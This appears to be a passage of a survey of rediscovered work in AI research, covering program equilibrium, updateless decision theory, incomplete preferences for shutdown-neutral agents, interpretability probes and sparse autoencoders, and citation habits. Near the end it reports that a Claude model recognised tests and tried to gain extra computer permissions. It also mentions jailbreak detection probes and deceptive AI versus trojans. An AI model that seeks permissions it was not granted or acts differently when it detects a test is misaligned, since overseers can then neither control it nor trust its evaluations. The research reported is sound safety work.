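In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses a version in which the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets one more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect, although both would prefer that both cooperate.

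The prediction changes if each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. A program can then cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and defect otherwise. When both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. At least four authors published or circulated versions of this result over 20 years.

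The economist Preston McAfee had the idea first, in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard reached it independently and added a note about McAfee's paper after learning of it just before his own was printed. Howard credited the notion of players who can recognise each other's type to the economist Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with their code numbers written on their foreheads.

The difficult part for Howard was writing a program that recognises itself. It can't contain a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. His program has two halves, a set of instructions and the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the first half of its opponent matches the quoted text, and that the second half is that text in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in BASIC, 37 lines long. He also imagined a tournament in which five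 of these programs and five that always defect each play all the others once. The self-recognising programs score 13 points each and the defectors 9.

In 1998 the economist Ariel Rubinstein included the result in a book on bounded rationality, citing both Howard and McAfee. He described the programs as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and extended the result to other two-player games. An outcome can be stable if each player has an action that would stop the other from gaining by deviating.

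Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept in *Program Equilibrium*. In his programming language, a program can refer directly to its own text and to its opponent's, so the self-recognition trick is unnecessary. He also proved more generally that, for any number of players who may choose their actions at random, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

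Tennenholtz's reference list omits McAfee, Howard's paper and Rubinstein's book. His text mentions conditional moves "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson", and a footnote cites the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on the prisoner's dilemma. He probably meant J. V. Howard, although Nigel Howard had also analysed conditional moves, in 1971. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a "rigorous and actual approach" to implementing such moves, but J. V. Howard's BASIC program had already provided one in 1988. Tennenholtz probably knew of the earlier work only at second hand.

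Howard recognised a serious weakness in the exact-copy program. Adding a few spaces to one line creates a different program, and the two versions defect against each other. He described cooperating with more kinds of opponent without being open to exploitation as "a genuine problem". Running an opponent's code to predict its move does not solve this, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

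Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way round the problem at a workshop held by MIRI. Their simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. One might expect two FairBots to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate, by an argument that Vladimir Slepnev had worked out in an unpublished draft:

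1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
3. The formal system in which FairBot searches can prove step 2, since it follows from FairBot's code.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. FairBot therefore finds a proof of P and cooperates.

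The wording of the code does not matter, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. No program can exploit FairBot as long as the formal system proves only true statements. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 3 by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof, before it cooperates, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

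| Work | When the program cooperates | Main addition | Earlier work credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard (1988) | The opponent is an exact copy | A working self-recognising program | Binmore; McAfee in a late note |
| Rubinstein (1998) | The opponent is an exact copy | Other two-player games | Binmore, McAfee, Howard |
| Tennenholtz (2004) | The opponent is an exact copy | The name; any number of players | Howard, through an encyclopedia |
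| Barasz and colleagues (2014) | It can prove that the opponent cooperates | Cooperation between different programs | Binmore, McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz |

Barasz and colleagues wrote that Tennenholtz had "reproduced" the result of Howard and McAfee, though they missed Rubinstein's book. These alignment researchers therefore gave a fuller history than Tennenholtz, who named the concept. Later papers differ in whom they credit. *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, credits Tennenholtz with introducing the concept. So does *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which adapts the proof-based approach to programs with limited resources. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also cites McAfee and Howard.

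*Robust program equilibrium* (2018) offers a simpler remedy for endless simulation. Its program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Each round of simulation has some chance of being the last, so the process ends. The proof-based approach is still in use, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the FairBot argument in an appendix.

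Neither McAfee nor Howard could easily have read the other, so theirs was loosely a simultaneous discovery. Tennenholtz's version of the basic result was at least partly a rediscovery, but his general theorem was new. Reading Howard could have alerted Tennenholtz to the problem of near-identical programs, which his own paper does not discuss. Premise 4 is false for the safety researchers, who knew about the problem and solved it under idealised conditions. They acknowledge that real agents rarely have reliable access to each other's code, and that the searches for proofs might take impractically long.

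### Keeping to a plan

FairBot does well because its opponent can tell in advance what it will do. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009, partly in response to situations like this. An ordinary agent updates its beliefs on what it has seen and then picks the best action. An updateless agent follows the policy, or rule for responding to every possible observation, that would have looked best before it saw anything.

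Another LessWrong member, Vladimir Nesov, gave the best-known illustration. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An updateless agent pays even after seeing tails, when paying just loses it $100.

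Philosophers had already defended similar behaviour. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen considered people who foresee that they will later want to abandon their best plan. He argued that a rational person could be resolute, adopting the best plan and keeping to it because it was best, whereas the usual advice was to choose only among plans one would actually carry out. In the coin example, a resolute person who agreed to the game beforehand would pay after tails.

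The two theories differ if the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. A resolute person has no earlier plan to keep, while an updateless agent follows the plan it would have made before the toss. Dai's theory also treats a decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places, such as inside the predictor, whereas McClennen was mainly concerned with one person's choices over time.

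David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is closer to program equilibrium. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return, while a "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever pays best at the time. Gauthier did not assume that people could read each other perfectly. Suppose half the population is of each type, and they meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with Howard's payoffs. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. The average payoffs are

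constrained: 1 + p/2 − q/2

straightforward: 1 + q

Constrained maximisers do better only if p is more than three times q. Programs that read each other's code are the extreme case, in which p is 1 and q is 0.

Economists came to the subject through a puzzle about memory. In 1997 Michele Piccione and Rubinstein described a driver who has to pass two identical-looking intersections and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability x at each intersection, he can expect

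4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when x is 2/3. But when he reaches an intersection, he should think there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If he uses that belief to choose a new x for both intersections, the best choice is 1/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver controls only what he does at the intersection he is at. If he treats his probability of continuing at the other one as fixed at 2/3, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to deviate from the plan.

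An updateless agent also continues with probability 2/3, because that is the best policy as judged from the start. Dai knew the economists' debate and discussed it on LessWrong a month after proposing his theory. His original proposal did not mention McClennen or Gauthier, but it was a forum post with no reference list, so the omission is weak evidence of what he had read. In 2010 the philosopher Christopher Meacham published a very similar theory in an academic journal, which suggests simultaneous discovery.

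Dai reworked an older idea for a new purpose, designing agents that other agents can copy or predict. The earlier debate might have helped most by supplying objections. Derek Parfit had argued in 1984 that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. On this view, someone who has seen the coin land tails could accept that being disposed to pay was a good bet and still rationally refuse to pay. William MacAskill made a related criticism in 2019 of functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's proposal.

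### Whether rational agents need complete preferences

Nearly all these theories assume that an agent has a utility function to maximise. People on the forums often argued that any sufficiently capable agent must behave as if it had one, because otherwise it would waste resources. Yudkowsky set out a version of this argument in "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities", on LessWrong in 2019. For instance, an agent with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap to something it preferred, and end up with what it had at the start but less money.

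The argument is less convincing against incomplete preferences, where an agent prefers neither of two options but is not indifferent either. Suppose someone prefers neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a musician. If they were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make them prefer law, so if they still have no preference, their preferences are incomplete.

The standard theorem on utility functions, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes completeness as an axiom, though they allowed in 1944 that it might be unrealistic. In "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" (1962), Aumann dropped the assumption and showed that there is still a function that gives A a higher number than B whenever the agent prefers A, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Economists later represented agents with incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions,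 where the agent prefers A to B only if every function ranks A higher.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley spelled out the consequence for alignment researchers in a 2023 forum post, "There are no coherence theorems". He argued that the theorems people usually cited do not prove that agents without a utility function must pursue losing strategies. The obvious way to exploit incomplete preferences takes two trades. An agent that has A and no preference between A and B may swap A for B. If it also has no preference between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A, it may then swap B for A− and end up worse off than it started.

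Thornley's answer was that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B then refuses to trade B for A−. This rule makes the agent's choice depend on its past, much as McClennen's resolute choice does, but leaves its preferences incomplete. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied on the forum that such an agent could often do better by committing in advance to trade-offs that would make its preferences more complete. If so, incomplete preferences may be consistent but hard to preserve as an agent becomes more capable.

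Forum members had given the subject some attention. Wentworth had argued in 2019 that a committee whose members can each veto a change has incomplete preferences and still cannot be exploited. But the general argument about utility functions continued to circulate without the qualification that Aumann's work called for, and his result reached the forum late.

Premise 5, that knowing the older work would have changed the later work, has better support here than in the other three cases, because incomplete preferences proved useful for the shutdown problem. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, but to prefer better results to worse ones when the shutdown time is the same. Such an agent would have little reason to spend effort preventing shutdown, and unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it would not need to trust the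 person shutting it down. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way.

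## Interpretability: two communities studying the same networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. NLP researchers have done this with language models since about 2016. A second community, with close ties to AI safety, took up the same models in 2021 and developed its own terms, meeting places and reading lists. Most of the work that critics say this second community missed was less than ten years old and concerned similar networks, so neither the age of the work nor a gap between disciplines can explain much of the alleged oversight.

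### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer of the network changes the list. Researchers call these numbers activations.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To find out whether a model represents grammatical tense, a researcher records its activations on sentences in the past and present tense and trains a probe to tell the two tenses apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense, though the model may not use it.

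Activation patching tests whether part of a network affects the output. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the activations in one part of the network with those from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", that part can influence which city the model names, but the model may not normally use it to choose the city. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which patching changed the answer through a route that the network had not been using.

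Interpretability would be easier if each neuron stood for one concept. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction. For example, two neurons can store three concepts:

- cats = (1, 0)
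- bridges = (−0.5, 0.87)
- taxes = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network checks for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. If the text is only about cats, the check gives 1 for cats and −0.5 for the other two concepts, which clearly identifies cats. But if all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and the information is lost, so superposition works only when few concepts occur at once.

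A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It converts the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then uses z to calculate a reconstruction ĥ of the original activations. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty on the non-zero entries of z)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that each entry of z, called a latent, will correspond to one concept. Training needs no labelled examples, so an SAE might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Afterwards, another language model usually labels each latent by reading the texts that activate it. Researchers can also steer a model by raising a latent's value while it writes, for instance to make it bring up the Golden Gate Bridge.

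### How the second community formed

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, attribute the split to a historical accident. By 2018 NLP had a workshop dedicated to interpretability, BlackboxNLP, and in 2020 the ACL conference gave the subject its own track. NLP researchers studied probes, individual neurons and attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in a series of posts that began in March 2020. Most interpretability research at the time was about image classifiers and used saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Other researchers increasingly doubted these methods, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from them. Circuits are groups of connected neurons that carry out a computation together. Studying them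 was a new approach in computer vision.

In 2021 the researchers behind the series, some of whom had moved to Anthropic, turned to language models. Many of the newcomers were from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, and joined because they thought understanding language models might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But Saphra and Wiegreffe write that, in NLP, the movement's goals and methods were "a direct continuation of the existing field".

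The two groups rarely met. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their findings on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers were also unaware that the new community existed.

Popular guides for newcomers often started with papers from 2021 or 2022. A 2022 guide by Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had used it on neural networks in 2020. The 2022 paper cites one of those groups, so the guide omitted the earlier credit, but the paper did not rediscover the method.

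Once the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that a paper on controlling models through their activations ignored about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that current research often reinvents older methods and rediscovers older findings. Both have published in the older field, and much of their evidence for the clash consists of social media posts. But they also credit the newcomers with real advances, such as the discovery of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If a text reads "ABABA", one part of the network finds an earlier "A" and another identifies what came after it, so the model predicts "B". Earlier studies had described such parts individually but had not explained how pairs of them work together.

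The separate names still hinder literature searches. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched a large database for publications from 2024 and found 960 on "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". They explain that some researchers who work on mechanistic interpretability do not know the term, and that much of the other work in the field appeared on blogs, which the database does not cover.

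Relations have improved since then. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the dispute led each side to reconsider its methods. Nanda, several Anthropic researchers and Atticus Geiger, who led one of the groups that used activation patching in 2020, all helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

### Casper's charge of reinvention

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT who posts on the Alignment Forum as scasper, made the most detailed complaint in 2023. He argued that safety researchers who study interpretability had cut themselves off from the wider field and had reinvented or renamed several of its ideas. He had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

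His main example is superposition. He listed several earlier terms for the same or similar ideas.

| Year | Authors | Term | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Simon Thorpe | Distributed coding | A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions |
| 2012 | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues | Entanglement | Neurons mix up separate properties of the input |
| 2016 | Sanjeev Arora and colleagues | Polysemous words, superposition | The vector for a word combines the vectors for its meanings |
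| 2020 | Olah and colleagues | Polysemantic neurons, superposition | A neuron responds to unrelated features because circuits spread features across neurons |

Distributed coding corresponds almost directly to superposition. Work by Arora and colleagues is also close to superposition research, in method as well as vocabulary. They represented each word as a list of numbers and found that the list for an ambiguous word such as "tie" was roughly a weighted sum of the lists for its separate meanings. They recovered the meanings by expressing each word as a combination of a few directions from a set of about 2,000. An SAE does much the same with a network's activations.

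Entanglement is a looser match for superposition. If two neurons store two concepts but each neuron responds to both, the concepts are entangled, and measuring along different axes would separate them completely. No change of axes can separate three concepts stored in two neurons, because there are only two axes. Polysemantic neurons can occur in both cases, but superposition refers only to the second, so "superposition" is more than a new word for entanglement.

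The documents also suggest that Olah and colleagues knew of the research on entanglement. Their 2020 paper mentions it briefly without citing any of it, and comments that it mostly dealt with known features in generative models. Casper accepted that they seemed to be aware of it, and that a 2022 Anthropic paper on superposition discussed related work much more thoroughly. Premise 4, that the later authors missed this research, is therefore doubtful, and the case is better described as partial renaming with too little credit. It is less clear whether Olah and colleagues knew of the work by Arora and colleagues in 2020.

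Casper also pointed to another 2022 paper from Anthropic, which made neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete, but said little about earlier uses of such competition. AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, had already used a form of it. Casper also argued that explaining a network as a readable program is a version of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to match a given behaviour. Textbooks in that field explain why the problem gets so hard for large programs.

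Some replies to his post supported him, and one commenter added that a method the safety community had developed for testing explanations of networks resembled work Geiger and colleagues had been publishing since 2020. Others thought he had overstated the parallels. One accepted that researchers might learn from program synthesis but said calling this reinvention or renaming was "far too strong". Another rejected his comparison between deceptive AI and trojans, harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model and that a particular input triggers. A model with a trojan behaves very differently when it receives that input, while deception may be much less distinct and depends partly on how we judge the model's reasoning.

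A third critic objected that reframing old ideas can be valuable in itself. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but thought this instance had caused "generational confusion and insularity". He said the different terms had confused and limited him personally. He considered the missing citations a smaller problem than the line of research the 2020 paper had started, which duplicated existing work. His example of a concrete loss was that the safety community had mostly neglected useful methods, developed in research on entanglement, for training networks to be interpretable from the start. His post does not show that those methods would have worked on large language models.

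### What older work on probing could have taught

Probes and SAEs make it easier to test whether older work would have made a difference (premise 5). By 2019, NLP researchers had learned that a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many probes had seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A flexible probe can learn a task from its own training examples, regardless of what the network represents.

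In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy called a control task. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Suppose probes of this kind identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also predict arbitrary labels with 92% accuracy. Much of their success could then come from memorising words, so the 97% is weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

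SAEs need to be compared with simpler methods for a similar reason. A plausible label for a latent does not show that the SAE has found something those methods would miss. Interest in SAEs began to grow rapidly in 2023, and three teams published substantial comparisons in early 2025.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They compared probes trained on SAE latents with five standard methods trained directly on activations, including logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data.

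Most of the tests simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation examples, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new examples. In ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no consistent benefit in the harder conditions either.

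A latent that responded to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, it did only moderately better than chance, apparently because it responded to the English phrase rather than the concept.

They also investigated why an earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAEs. Their own SAE probes, which used only the last token (the last word or part of a word), beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes combined information from the whole text, as in the Anthropic study, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines used the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%. Two of the researchers described this pattern in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, where they admitted that they "really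 wanted SAEs to win".

The second comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts in text and how well they steer a model towards them. It used two layers in each of two Gemma models from Google, with 144 training examples per concept. For detection, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. For steering, another language model rated whether each response included the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2.

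| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

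Difference in means takes the average activations for texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average for texts that do not. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering, and even counting words was much better at detection than choosing a latent by its label. Choosing the latent with the training examples instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the gap in detection came from poor labels, but it did not improve steering. SAEs did steer better than linear probes, which are also a simpler method.

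In the third comparison, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous text in capital letters.

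Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single SAE latent could not even fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents did well on similar examples but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing its own results, the other two studies and several smaller ones.

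These studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the first and the third. Leading members of the newer community therefore did much of the testing themselves.

Researchers who knew the probing literature would probably have run such tests sooner. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random weights, and Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained networks. NLP researchers had seen the same warning sign with probes in 2018 and 2019. Premise 5 therefore has better support here than in most of the other cases. But machine learning researchers in every area know to use baselines, so they did not need the history of NLP to think of these tests. Control tasks also check whether a probe has memorised its labels, which is a different question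 from whether SAEs are useful.

### What changed in 2026

Later research has been more favorable to steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that bad labels had hurt the SAEs' performance in *AxBench*. They labeled latents by matching them to the tags from users' posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With latents chosen this way, steering scores on several topics were about as high as the LoRA score in *AxBench*, though still below prompting.

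The comparison is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which used other concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting did better with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved as well. Their approach also needs labelled examples, whereas one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they can be trained without them.

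*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports less favourable results from a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7–9% of these features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features behind them.

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and concluded that differences in tasks, baselines and available information explain much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a 2026 comparison, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations and 42.3 when applied through an SAE. The researchers used different layers for the two methods, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. The survey also traces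 the idea to 2018 NLP work by Trifonov and colleagues, who made sparse, interpretable representations of sentences five years before SAEs became popular.

Developers still use both probes and SAEs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic used both to examine its Claude Mythos Preview model. With a linear probe, researchers estimated that the model recognised it was being tested between 8% and 17% of the time. They used an SAE to study cases in which the model tried to gain extra permissions on a computer, and found active latents for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing these latents made the model more aggressive, apparently because the concepts had been restraining it. A linear probe would have been a poor way to find these latents, because the researchers would have had to choose the concepts in advance.

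## Why older work is missed, and what language models change

In several of these cases, later authors missed work that was only a few years old, so age alone cannot explain why researchers overlook useful results. Other proposed causes, some much better supported than others, are changes in vocabulary, the number of new papers, reviewers' requests, the arrival of people from other fields, and the habit of citing one's own circle.

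### Vocabulary and volume

A keyword search for "adversarial examples" misses older papers about "evasion", and machine learning researchers keep coining new terms. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* reports that NeurIPS titles contained 0.33 acronyms per 100 words in 1987 and 3.21 in 2024. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS papers appear fewer than ten times, compared with 79% across science. Medical abstracts contain even more acronyms, but many are standard abbreviations for drugs, diseases and statistics, which a searcher can guess.

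These counts show that the vocabulary is fragmented, but not that anyone missed a paper because of it. A problem in mathematics gives more direct evidence. In 1961 Paul Erdős asked a question about integrals along a path to infinity. A 1984 paper proved something more general, but it was about "subharmonic functions" and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), an online list of Erdős's problems still marked the question as open when researchers gave it to GPT-5, which found the 1984 paper.

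NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024. Reference lists grew more slowly, from an average of 11 entries in 1987 to 55 in 2024, and they shrank after 2022, which the NeurIPS study does not explain. The average list was equal in number to more than a tenth of that year's NeurIPS papers in 1987, but about 1% in 2024. Authors therefore leave out a growing share of the literature even though they cite five times as many works.

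The growing number of papers has not by itself pushed old work out of reference lists, as earlier studies of science as a whole also found. Hook (2026) found in *The machine use of human beings* that the ages of references in journals across all fields have changed little since 1990. About 45% of references are to work from the previous five years and about 10% are to work more than 20 years old, and the recent trend is towards a wider spread of ages.

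### Reviewers and newcomers

A reviewer who asks for a comparison with the newest system is also asking for a recent reference. Wahle and colleagues suggested this as a cause, but the evidence is indirect. Papers with older references get lower scores for the newness of their experiments, but we can't tell from those scores what reviewers asked authors to add. ICLR makes its reviews available, and in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 28,000 of them to study writing quality. A researcher could search the same reviews for requested references and record the age of each.

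Requests for a new comparison do harm only if that comparison replaces an older, simpler one.

The effect of newcomers is also uncertain. People who entered interpretability from outside NLP often started from recent reading lists, but newcomers bring their own field's literature. For example, a professor of law and economics co-authored the 2018 paper that explained incomplete contracts to alignment researchers. Nobody seems to have counted which effect is more common.

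### Citing within a circle

Researchers often cite people they know. Liu and colleagues used a co-author network to study NLP papers and found that 7–10% of citations went to the citing researchers themselves or to someone they had published with. The rate was highest for citations that supported a claim. The network covers only 2015 to 2024, and Liu and colleagues could place only about a quarter of the citations in it. Still, a habit of citing collaborators must favour recent work, because anyone who stopped publishing in 1980 has no current collaborators.

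*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers study present harms such as biased decisions, while safety researchers concentrate more on loss of control and catastrophic risks. Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

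The division is less complete than the first figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used keywords from both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also measured co-authorship, because they consider citations a noisy sign of engagement. But researchers can read and cite people they never work with, so the co-authorship figures do not show that either camp ignores the other's papers. There seems to be no comparable study of citations between the two camps, and the collection of conference papers excludes forum posts.

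### Industry funding

Gnewuch and colleagues grouped the roughly 50,000 AI conference papers in their dataset by the funding declared in the acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, the average age of references was 4.79 years in industry-funded papers, 4.92 in papers with public or non-profit funding, and 5.03 in papers with no declared funding.

The largest of these gaps is about three months. Industry-funded papers cite newer work, but this doesn't establish that the funding changes what authors cite. NLP papers make up 31% of the industry-funded group, and they cite recent work regardless of who funds them. Companies may also prefer to fund new topics, which have little old work to cite. A fairer test would compare papers on the same topic from the same year. The funding categories are also imprecise, since a paper by a company's own staff may list no funder and so be counted as unfunded.

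Industry funding could explain little of the field's tendency to cite recent work. Only about a tenth of the papers had such funding, so even if it caused the whole three-month gap, it would lower the average reference age at these conferences by about a week.

The evidence that industry-funded research is insular is also weaker than it first appears. Industry-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than other papers cite them, but the equivalent gap is larger for both publicly funded and unfunded papers.

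### What language models suggest

Language models could weaken some of these causes, because they can match ideas that have different names and their suggestions depend little on who knows whom. Liu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1,746 NLP papers from 2025, whose human authors mostly cited work about three years old. They removed each sentence containing a citation and gave the model the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the removed sentence cited. The model had to name that many real papers and write a replacement sentence. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the reference lists.

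| | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that contrast a work with the paper's own | 19% | 11–17% |
| Average age of contrasted works | 2.25 years | 1.6–3.3 years older |
| Citation counts of supporting works | – | 1.3–4.5 times the human figure |
| Citations to oneself or a direct co-author | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |

The models often removed criticism. When the human sentence contrasted a work with the author's own, the model's version kept the contrast only 35–51% of the time and cited something in support instead 12–31% of the time. An author who accepted these sentences could lose the baseline comparison the paper most needed. Giving GPT-5.1 web search hardly changed the tone.

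The older references are not old enough to do much for neglected older work. A reference two or three years older than the human choice dates from about 2020. An author who cites a famous 2020 paper instead of a little-known one from 2023 has an older reference list but learns nothing more about the control theory of the 1970s. Recovering neglected work means finding relevant papers that few people cite, and a preference for highly cited papers makes that harder.

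Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) found the same preference in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. They asked models without web search to fill in the references of 166 machine learning papers. The real works GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers had cited. The gap was especially wide for works from 1988 or earlier, so even its old suggestions tended to be famous. About a third of GPT-4's suggestions matched no paper in the database, and these tended to appear where the papers had cited their least-known sources.

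Hook suggests that a model learns a claim better when its training text repeats it often, so it tends to return a popular restatement of an idea instead of the original source. On this account, a question about the formula behind reward models would lead more easily to Bradley and Terry than to Zermelo. Work that nobody restates is even harder to find. In Hook's data, 41% of the subscription-only journal articles published since 1945 have no citations from later articles, and a system without a subscription can see little of them beyond the title and other basic details.

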